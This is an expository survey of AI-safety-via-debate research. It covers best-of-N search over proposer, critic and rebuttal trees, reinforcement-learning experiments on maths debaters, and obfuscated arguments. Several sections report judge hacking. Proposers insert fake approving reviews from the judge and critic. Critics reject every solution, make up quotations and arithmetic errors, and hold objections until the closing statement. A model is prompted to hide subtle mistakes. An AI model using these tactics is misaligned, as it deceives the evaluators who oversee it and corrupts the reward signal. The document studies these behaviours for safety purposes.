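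Both runs used model judges, and later work suggests that people may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that were not trained to debate argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. These models had less room to improve than the people, but model judges showed no comparable gain in most of the paper's other settings either.

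The outcome measure in both training runs was judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. It is the relevant measure if people want to use the debate itself to answer questions. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes such a goal for the reading task, which is to get expert-level performance from a judge who has not read the story. Answer accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right when it answers for itself, matters more to someone who wants to improve a model through debate.

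Judge accuracy can rise while answer accuracy stays the same. In the 2024 run, both speeches in every training pair defended the same answer, so the model learned which argument for an answer was more convincing, not which answer to prefer. The only reported accuracy for its own answers, 66%, was measured before DPO. A more accurate judge could provide better rewards for training a model's answers, but neither run used rewards this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did, by letting one model write its own solutions to mathematics problems and measuring how many were right.

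## Best-of-N search through a proposer and critic game

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, measured how often the proposer's own answer was right, whereas both training runs on reading comprehension measured how often the judge was right. Without training any models, they sampled many answers, critiques and rebuttals for each question, had a weaker judge score them, and calculated which answers a proposer would give if both sides chose their moves to win.

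They wanted to test the rules of a debate with little compute before starting a training run. If a training run fails, the cause may be the rules or the training settings, and a search without training rules out the settings. According to Draganov and Robertson's *learnings from starting an ai safety research team*, the study is the first on debate from Arcadia Alignment, a London team of eight that works closely with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team.

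The study compares three games. In the first, the judge scores the answer alone, as in RLAIF. The second adds a critique, and the third also adds the proposer's rebuttal. The critic is instructed not to concede that an answer is right, whereas the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with the proposer.

### Scoring the tree from the leaves up

In the game with a critique, the tree has $N$ answers to the question and $M$ critiques of each answer. The calculation starts at the end of the debate and works back to the beginning:

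1. The judge reads each answer together with one of its critiques and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right.
2. For each answer, the critic draws $m$ of the critiques and keeps the one that leads to the lowest score. The expected score under this choice becomes the answer's value.
3. The proposer draws $n$ of the answers and keeps the one with the highest value.
4. The answer key shows how likely the kept answer is to be right. This is the proposer's accuracy.

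A rebuttal adds a layer at the bottom of the tree. For each critique, the proposer picks the highest-scoring rebuttal. The critic then chooses among the critiques using scores that already account for those rebuttals.

With unlimited search, the proposer would choose the answer that does best against its most damaging critique,

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_c J(a,c),$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for answer $a$ after critique $c$. This is the same pattern as in the two-statement debates of the 2018 proposal, where an answer wins if it survives every objection.

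Nobody has to carry out the draws in steps 2 and 3, because a formula gives their result. Rank the $N$ items from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, from the point of view of the player who is choosing. The player draws $n$ times with replacement, so the same item can come up more than once, and keeps the best. The chance of ending up with the item of rank $r$ is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n .$$

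The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $r$, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 answers, the chance that the best draw is the top answer is 2% with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with 20. The chance that it is among the top five is 10%, 65% and 88%, respectively. Once the judge has scored the tree, the researchers can therefore calculate the outcome for any $n$ and $m$ without generating more text.

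### A worked example

Suppose a model has written one right and one wrong answer, and the judge alone scores the wrong one 0.9 and the right one 0.8. A proposer that searches against this judge will prefer the wrong answer. With ten draws, it picks the right answer 0.1% of the time, compared with 50% if it picks at random.

The critic then writes two critiques of each answer. They lower the wrong answer's score to 0.3 or 0.7, and the right answer's to 0.7 or 0.75. If the critic picks a critique at random, the wrong answer scores 0.5 on average and the right one 0.725. The right answer now scores higher, so the proposer finds it 99.9% of the time with ten draws.

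If the critic always uses its most damaging critique, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7. The gap is wider, but the proposer's search depends only on which answer ranks higher, so its accuracy stays the same.

Now the critic adds a false critique of the right answer, such as an invented input on which the program supposedly fails. The judge believes it and lowers the answer's score to 0.1.

| What the judge reads | Right answer | Wrong answer | Search favours |
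|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.80 | 0.90 | wrong |
| Random critique | 0.725 | 0.50 | right |
| Best of two critiques | 0.713 | 0.40 | right |
| Most damaging critique | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Random critique, spurious one included | 0.517 | 0.50 | right |
| Best of two, spurious one included | 0.372 | 0.40 | wrong |
| Most damaging critique, spurious one included | 0.10 | 0.30 | wrong |

The average critique still slightly favours the right answer. But a critic that searches for the lowest score finds the spurious critique, and the proposer then learns to prefer the wrong answer. A rebuttal could fix this by showing that the invented input causes no failure. However, the proposer can also use a rebuttal to defend the wrong answer, which makes things worse if the judge believes it.

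### Models, questions and cost

In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, critiques and rebuttals, and Qwen3.6-35B judged them. The judge replied with one word, "yes" or "no", and its score came from the probabilities of the two words:

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} .$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Gould and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges.

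The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean. Gould and colleagues selected questions that Sonnet got right in more than 5% but at most 60% of eight attempts, so that search had something to improve. They call the questions open-ended because the proposer writes its own solution instead of choosing between options, but a program can check every solution.

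For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500 per question with Anthropic's batch discount. Judging added only about $3. At that rate, running one debater model on 28 questions costs around $14,000.

Earlier experiments used best-of-N for debaters with much less compute. Khan and colleagues, for example, put a placeholder where the opponent's turn would be and picked the argument that did best with the judge. The full tree takes more compute because it includes the opponent's actual replies.

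### Adding a critique and a rebuttal

On the programming problems, increasing the proposer's search against the judge alone from one draw to 20 raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On the ARC puzzles, the same search raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so searching against a weak judge does not always reduce accuracy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same kind of decline with early OpenAI models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human readers and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. As they searched harder for answers that a small model rated highly, the large model's rating of those answers first rose and then fell.

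They also explain why random errors alone should not cause such a fall. If a rating is the true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed, a higher rating still means higher quality on average. Search then improves quality less than the ratings suggest, but does not lower it on average. The falling accuracy on the programming problems therefore suggests that the judge consistently overrated certain wrong programs.

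On code and Lean, adding a critique lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy compared with searching against the judge alone. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and ARC but lowered it on Lean, where the judge's approval also rose.

Gould and colleagues do not explain the result on Lean. One possible reason is that the judge had to guess whether a proof would pass the Lean checker. The proposer had instructions to answer attacks on a lemma by stating its actual name and form, and a judge that cannot look the lemma up can't easily tell when the proposer has confidently made it up.

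The general pattern held for the other debaters and judges. It also held for 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet answered correctly in some but not all of 50 attempts, though rebuttals helped more on ARC in that sample. Rebuttals improved results on code and ARC, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that further speeches hardly changed the judge's verdicts. But the two studies used different measures and gave their critics different instructions.

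### Searching for the strongest critique

In all three domains, neither optimising the critic nor optimising the rebuttal measurably changed the proposer's accuracy. Prompting a model to criticise was enough on most questions. On code with rebuttals, a critic that searched seemed to help a little, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the gain was real.

Gould and colleagues give several reasons why their method would miss a small effect. If the proposer draws only a few answers, even a perfect critic cannot help much, because none of those answers may be right. A critic that draws only a few critiques rarely changes the order of the answers. Drawing many critiques could change the order more, but the estimate becomes noisy because it depends on a few extreme critiques. With 20 draws from a pool of 50, for instance, a third of the weight falls on a single critique.

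The average also hides differences between questions. Optimising the critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, because stronger critiques were better at identifying an input that makes the program fail.

One of these problems concerns a random walk on a tree with $N$ arms, each $M$ vertices long. The walker starts at the centre and paints every vertex it reaches, and the program has to compute the expected number of steps until the whole tree is painted. Sonnet's program used the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, a guess based on one sample case. In a weak critique, the critic calculated 6 steps for two arms of length one and admitted that the formula gave the same number. The judge still gave the program 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 steps for the same input, which brought the score down to 0.

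Both critiques miscalculated. The walker needs one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other, for a total of 5. The search rewarded the stronger critique for convincing the judge. The verdict was correct in this case because the formula does fail on this input, even though the critique gave the wrong number.

On another problem, optimising the critic lowered accuracy. Even the strongest critique contained no failing input. In it, the critic described a plausible flaw, that the program's search for the cheapest combination of machines could skip the best one, but then worked through two inputs and concluded that the program handled both correctly. When no critique contains good evidence, the critic's search can only select critiques for style or for luck with the judge.

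A follow-up analysis in the comments found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critique had a minimal effect except on code with rebuttals. It also reported that this kind of averaging beat majority voting by about 20 points.

The worked example shows why averaging over critiques matters. With the spurious critique included, a judge that sees one random critique of each answer could see any of six combinations. The right answer scores higher in three, ties in one and loses in two. Averaging over all the critiques always puts the right answer ahead. Even an unoptimised critic in this study therefore takes considerable compute, because each answer's score uses up to 50 critiques.

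### A control for thinking tokens

Gould and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the extra tokens rather than the criticism. They had Sonnet write new answers with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined, and the judge scored these answers without a debate.

Longer thinking raised accuracy in all three domains, but in two of them searching against the judge then lowered it. Debate did better than longer thinking on code and ARC, but worse on Lean. The Lean result suggests that Sonnet's proofs suffered mainly from too little reasoning before the answer.

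The control matches the length of a single debate, but the full tree uses tens of thousands of model calls per question. The comparison therefore doesn't show that debate is a better use of the same total compute. However, a larger pool of answers would not help where the judge prefers wrong answers.

Gould and colleagues also gave the judge more tokens on code, letting Qwen reason before each verdict and averaging eight verdicts per debate. This improved the result when the judge worked alone, but the critique and rebuttal still helped more than the judge's own reasoning. The critiques came from Sonnet, a stronger model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from opposition and how much from a stronger model's help.

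### Search as a stand-in for training

Gould and colleagues anticipate the objection that sampling a few dozen answers corresponds to a single training step, while real training takes many. They reply that a training step has only a small effect because it acts through the model's parameters, while best-of-N directly shows which outputs the reward favours. In their searches, the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 points, and in some settings ten samples were enough to produce judge hacking.

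Gao and colleagues provide some support for the comparison. They express the strength of best-of-N by how far it moves the distribution of answers away from the original model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} .$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true quality, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 1.4 for 10 draws and 2.0 for 20, while Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 draws, which gives a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of about 10. The searches through debates were therefore quite weak, and the decline on code at this level indicates that the judge is easy to exploit.

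Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-N does to achieve the same gain, so the same distance means different things for the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the scorer's rating, however, the two methods' curves looked similar, with a higher peak for reinforcement learning. Gould and colleagues conclude that the direction of their own curves may carry over to training, but the accuracy levels probably won't. They add that the comparison is less clear with two players.

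*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes the scorer's training data in the relationship and finds that performance grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons the scorer learned from and $K$ is the allowed distance from the original model. Beyond some point, more search therefore helps only if the scorer is trained on more comparisons. The relationship held for best-of-N and for a method that reweights the model's outputs, but both used a trained reward model as the scorer, with no opponent to criticise the answers.

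The tree also becomes too large for longer debates, since each extra turn multiplies the number of calls. The MCTS used in earlier work on text would save calls by exploring only promising branches, but Gould and colleagues decided against it because the branches worth exploring depend on how strong each player is. With a full tree, they can change the strength of the proposer or the critic after building it and recalculate the result without running a new search for each combination, as MCTS would require.

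The search needs finely graded scores, which restricts the choice of judge. A judge that reasons before answering gives only a yes or no, so with five verdicts per answer, many answers would tie at five out of five. The main experiments therefore used the probability of a single token as the score, although a realistic training run would use a judge that reasons.

The debaters had no hidden reasoning either, to save money. A critic without hidden reasoning starts listing flaws before it has found one, and often withdraws two or three objections before reaching a valid one. By then the judge is less likely to believe the critic. The critiques may therefore have been less useful than those from a model that reasons first. Gould and colleagues also did not test how much their results depend on the wording of the prompts, and 28 questions in three domains are too few for broad conclusions.

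Best-of-N also cannot show what a model would learn across questions. In training, a phrase that sways the judge on one problem is rewarded and becomes more likely on every other problem, but a search over answers to one question does not affect the next. A proposer in training can likewise learn a fixed critic's weaknesses and exploit them on other questions. This could explain why *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the opposite result for the critic. In its preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than RLAIF. Gould and colleagues suggest that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one, and their searches were probably too weak to produce such a proposer.

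## Reinforcement learning of debaters on mathematics

Two projects in 2026 used reinforcement learning, which best-of-N search only approximates, to train a proposer and a critic together on mathematics problems. A weaker, fixed judge provided the rewards. In both projects the proposer chose its own answer, so the researchers could measure how often it was right. The debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had to defend whichever answer they were assigned.

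### A small project with one random seed

The smaller project trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct and used Meta's weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. In the two-turn game, the proposer writes a solution and the critic responds. The four-turn game adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a closing statement by the critic. The critic speaks last in both games. Both players could reason in private before their first turn, and no piece of text could be longer than 768 tokens.

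The researchers compared these games with RLVR and with a consultancy in which the judge sees only the solution, as in RLAIF. They expected RLVR to do best, because its reward is based on the answer key, and consultancy to do worst. The model played eight debates on every problem. Training compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight proposers, and each critic's with the average for the eight critics. The researchers estimated that 100 training steps, each with 512 four-turn debates, cost about $250.

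The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate games reached accuracy between that of consultancy and RLVR, as the researchers had expected. With a copy of the untrained Qwen model as the judge, the methods did about equally well. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its decisions.

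These results come from a single random seed, so the ranking of the methods could be partly due to chance. The researchers also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, which may have helped debate.

### A better proposer and a worse judge

In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps while the proposer improved, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution strongly, whether or not it contained a mistake, with phrases such as "not sufficient as a proof". In the four-turn game, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and then call it incorrect in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also rejected more correct solutions over time, but the increase was slower and smaller.

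The proposer can still learn from such a judge if the judge rejects wrong solutions even more often than right ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. In a group with four of each, the average reward is 0.125. Right solutions average 0.075 above that and wrong ones 0.075 below, so training still favours the right ones. Arcadia Alignment, which ran the best-of-N search, also argues that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

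The researchers blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if the objection is false, and always speaks last. They suggest heavily penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both players write closing statements at the same time. They also consider the view that a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the proposer's answers improve, since users would see only those answers. But this works only while the judge still prefers correct solutions, and on questions without an answer key it would be hard to notice when the judge stops preferring them.

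### DeepMind's models and rewards

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a larger project. The team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems came from a private collection similar to AIME, split evenly between training and validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

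One network played both roles, with a different prompt for each. Both players reasoned in private before writing text for the judge to see. The judge voted eight times in each debate on whether the proposer's final answer was right. The proposer's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each reward would make it zero-sum without changing the best strategies.

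The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and subtracted a penalty that grew with every word over the limit. The limit didn't apply to the solution or to either player's private reasoning.

Training worked on one turn of the debate at a time:

1. The program chooses at random whether to train the solution or the critique.
2. The model writes any earlier turn once.
3. It then writes several versions of the chosen turn.
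4. The model completes the debate once for each version, and the judge votes.
5. The update uses the rewards of these versions and changes the model only through the chosen turn.

To train the critic, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. Because the critiques all address the same solution, differences in their rewards come from the critiques themselves and from noise in the judge's votes. This gives reinforcement learning part of the advantage of tree search, which also compares alternative statements at the same point in a debate.

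### Peak accuracy

The table gives the highest accuracy that each method reached on the validation problems, pooled over its runs.

| Method | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With RLVR's peak as the rough upper limit, debate closed the following share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR:

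$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\% .$$

This percentage is much less certain than it looks, because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 23%. The upper limit also comes from a single run.

The team calculates a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's, but warns that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although they tend to be right or wrong together, so eight attempts at one problem provide less evidence than attempts at eight different problems.

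### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The team counted a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answer key as judge hacking. Let $a$ be the number of right answers the judge approves, $b$ the wrong answers it rejects, $c$ the wrong answers it approves and $d$ the right answers it rejects. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}} .$$

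The following invented example shows how it behaves for 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| State of the judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Share approved | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 60 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 70% | 80% | 0.52 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 68 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 93% | 73% | 0.25 |
| Hacked by the critic | 10 of 70 | 29 of 30 | 11% | 39% | 0.16 |

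When the proposer hacks the judge, the judge approves nearly every answer. Most answers are right, so the share of correct verdicts falls by only 7 percentage points, but the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by half. The MCC also falls when the critic hacks the judge, so it can be used to detect both kinds of hacking.

In the RLAIF runs, the proposer's reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. In the debate runs, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

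### Accuracy late in training

Debate's steadier accuracy matters more than its two-point gain. The team could identify each run's best checkpoint only because it had an answer key. On open-ended questions, a developer would see the reward rise but have no clear sign of when to stop. RLAIF loses accuracy if training continues too long, while the stopping point matters much less with debate.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions, so the proposer changed less at each step than it did under RLAIF. An RLAIF run with the same low learning rate would help to separate this effect from the critic's. However, slower training is a less natural explanation for debate's higher peak. Debate's accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through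 training, so the proposer was not still climbing towards a later peak.

Two players can also keep changing while their win rates stay the same, so the team matched saved versions of each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against a fixed proposer until about 25%. The team found no clear sign of the cycles described as a risk in the 2018 proposal, in which players forget old skills and have to relearn them.

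The debate runs used more computation than RLAIF because they needed more steps and the model also had to write critiques. But RLAIF's accuracy fell as training went on, so running it for longer would not have closed the accuracy gap.

### How the proposer fooled the judge

In the RLAIF runs, the proposer learned to add fake comments from the judge or from the critic, whom the prompts call Bob. These runs had no critic, but under the judge's instructions Bob won if the answer was wrong. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

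In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, one at a time during the day, to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter next. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive right after lunch and that the secretary would type it first. Any of the letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, so it answered $2^7 = 128$. But letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of $k+1$ places in the order or be missing from it, and the correct total is

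$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704 .$$

After its calculation, the proposer added imaginary reviews in which Bob "can't find flaws" and the judge calls the logic clean. The real judge then repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

A trick like this works on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. In an experiment that supports this, training on a fifth of the problems greatly widened the gap between training and validation reward with RLVR, but widened it only a little with the judge. The DeepMind team concludes that ways of convincing a judge transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. If the judge is easy to fool on a few problems, the model may therefore learn to hack it on all the others.

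In the debate runs, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty, but it did not develop the same hacks. The critic could also be useful. On one problem, the proposer needed a cubic equation to have three positive solutions, but it checked only that the curve's slope could be zero somewhere, which is not enough. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one real solution at the value the proposer had chosen, so the answer could not be right, and the judge ruled against the proposer.

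The team does not know exactly why debate keeps the judge more accurate. The critic may draw attention to real mistakes, as in this example. It may also simply lower the rewards for all solutions, so the proposer would gain less from flattering the judge.

### Why critiques need a word limit

DeepMind's first debate runs had no word limit, and the critic hacked the judge by writing much longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour. The critic soon won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers now think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

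In a post on the project, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team explains that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. It can fit its attack to that solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. The team deliberately accepts some of this advantage. It compares the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible regardless of the truth, and it would keep only the proposer's first answer after training.

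Even with a word limit, the critic quibbled about the wording of problems, for instance whether a number had to be real or could be complex, though it also pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims. At 150 words, it used bold type and more aggressive language and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did by late in training, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. A second prompt that asked for the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour.

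A word limit may also prevent debaters from making good objections. Explaining a subtle mistake in a long solution can take more than 150 words, and a judge who does not understand the objection may approve the wrong answer. The DeepMind team hopes to replace the limits with other rules or with judges that are harder to mislead.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words per evaluation, so it could probably no longer solve the problems itself. Hacking became faster. The judge's MCC held up best in a three-turn debate where the proposer gave a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst in RLAIF. The proposer's accuracy was also highest with the rebuttal, lower with only a critique, and lowest in RLAIF. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal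 judge and only a critique.

In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage. This matches the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues studied, where later speeches hardly changed the verdicts. The result with the weakened judge differs from theirs, possibly because training against that judge taught the critic to bluff. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. A rebuttal can expose such claims, but there is less to expose when an untrained critic argues sincerely.

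The rebuttals were also poorly argued, with the proposer writing in capitals and accusing the critic of misconduct. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone.

During training, the MCC fell about as fast for the weakened judge with a rebuttal as for the normal judge with a critique, but from a lower starting point. The team takes this as a sign that the speed of the decline may matter more for the final accuracy than the judge's starting MCC.

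### Prompts that ask for wrong answers

Another experiment tested whether debate training could correct a model that starts out trying to deceive. The proposer was prompted to solve the problem privately, hide a subtle mistake in its visible solution and reach a wrong final answer that would still convince the judge. Accuracy began much lower than usual. At first, the proposer sometimes revealed its intentions, as in one solution that included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer."

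Training then overrode the prompt, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as with the normal prompt. This happened in both RLAIF and debate, although the judge again stayed more accurate in debate. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than making a false answer convincing. The reward pushed the critic in the opposite direction, and training overrode a prompt to be honest.

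With the weakened judge, the team also prompted the critic to mislead. This critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge believed many of them and became less accurate, but the proposer still reached roughly the same peak as with an ordinary critic. As in the smaller project, a proposer could improve while the judge was often wrong.

The researchers call this a mild test. Training can easily override a prompt, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might behave differently.

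### Other ways to protect the judge

The DeepMind team also tested ways to prevent hacking that didn't use a critic. In one variant, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The team hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the proposer hacked this judge even faster than in RLAIF, because the judge's preference also depended on things other than correctness. In another variant, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy reached a lower peak than in RLAIF and later fell faster. The team suspects that following the format left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics.

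Letting the judge declare a draw didn't help either. In preliminary runs, debate with this option did about as well as RLAIF or worse.

### Differences between the two projects

| | Smaller project | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, two hardest levels | similar to AIME |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
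| Debate runs | one random seed | four runs |
| Accuracy of the proposer | rose | rose, then stayed level |
| Judge during debate training | rejected more right answers | stayed stable for much longer |

The DeepMind team writes that in the smaller project, which appeared earlier, Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions before training. In DeepMind's view, this is why the smaller team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the problems artificially harder. DeepMind's own problems left room to improve at both solving and criticising without such a limit. The team also stresses that the smaller project found that accuracy rose while hacking got worse, whereas its own main result is a reduction in hacking.

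The two projects' results differ less than this suggests, because the critic also hacked DeepMind's judge when its critiques had no word limit. The smaller project's limit of 768 tokens allows more than 500 words, over three times DeepMind's highest limit, so its critic may have had enough room to overwhelm the judge. But the projects differ in many other ways, and only a run with the smaller project's models and DeepMind's word limit could test this explanation.

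The two projects' results on the proposer's accuracy are harder to reconcile. Accuracy kept rising in the smaller project despite the critic's hacking, but collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a limit. DeepMind's critic may have taken the hacking further. If a critic wins against right and wrong solutions alike, the proposer no longer earns more reward for right ones. The smaller project's judge presumably still accepted right solutions somewhat more often than wrong ones, and its runs may have ended before that difference disappeared.

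### Whether the critic has to learn

DeepMind concludes that the critic has to train together with the proposer, because debate with a frozen critic was no better than RLAIF in preliminary runs. In its search, however, Arcadia Alignment found no measurable gain from optimising a prompted critic.

Neither result is firm, because Arcadia's method could have missed a small effect and DeepMind gives no accuracy figures for its frozen critics. If both results hold, several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

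The proposer in DeepMind's runs had time to learn tricks that work on every problem, such as writing fake reviews. Only a critic that keeps learning can start to point them out. In Arcadia's search, such tricks could not spread from one question to another.

The critics' instructions may also matter. Arcadia's prompt forbade the critic to concede, so the critic attacked every answer from the start. DeepMind's default prompt told the critic to confirm right solutions, and early in training it conceded often. If the frozen critics had similar instructions, they may have accepted many wrong answers. Training would then have taught DeepMind's critic to keep disputing answers, as Arcadia's prompt already required its critic to do.

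Another possible reason is the critic's ability relative to the judge's. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check, before using debate for rewards, that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Arcadia's critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a stronger model than its judge and may have met this condition without training. DeepMind's model started out slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems, so it may have needed training to become a useful critic.

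In a separate experiment, DeepMind froze the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly. The critic learned to do so reasonably well. When the reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. Learning to classify solutions more accurately may therefore not be enough to make a critic more useful to the judge.

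Much of the benefit in Arcadia's search came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques of each answer, whereas DeepMind's training scheme uses only one critique per solution. The eight votes reduce the noise from the judge but not from the choice of critique. A frozen critic might do better in training if each solution's reward were averaged over several critiques.

The benefit could come from practice at criticism rather than from a stronger opponent. DeepMind's proposer and critic share one network, so learning to find mistakes in solutions might also help the model avoid them. The team also mentions the risk that the two roles interfere with each other's learning. Training two separate networks would show which effect is larger but take twice the memory.

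A direct test would repeat DeepMind's debate runs with a frozen copy of the starting model as the critic, prompted never to concede. An untrained critic is also the control the smaller team was most interested in adding to its own experiment.

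## Arguments that cannot be refuted in time, and protocols designed against them

The critics in the mathematics debates could help the judge only when they found the mistake in a solution. Sometimes both debaters know that an argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it before the debate ends. A dishonest debater can build such arguments on purpose. Two later versions of debate change the rules to deal with them.

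### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting example, Bob could always name the half of the range where Alice's count was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when he can't. Alice defends a false answer with a long argument in which a few steps are false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, but he can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being false. If one step in 1,000 is false, challenging a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error.

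Honest arguments can be just as long as dishonest ones, so the judge can't simply distrust long arguments. Every step the judge checks is right if Alice is honest, and almost every step is right if she is dishonest. In both cases, Bob says there is probably a mistake somewhere.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any smaller factors. Bob says it does, and gives a fast test for whether a number has smaller factors, with a proof that the test works. Alice says it has none. She picks a number X and claims there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of her claims is false, but if Bob always knew which one to attack, he could factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate, since Bob could probably convince the judge that a mistake in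 his proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

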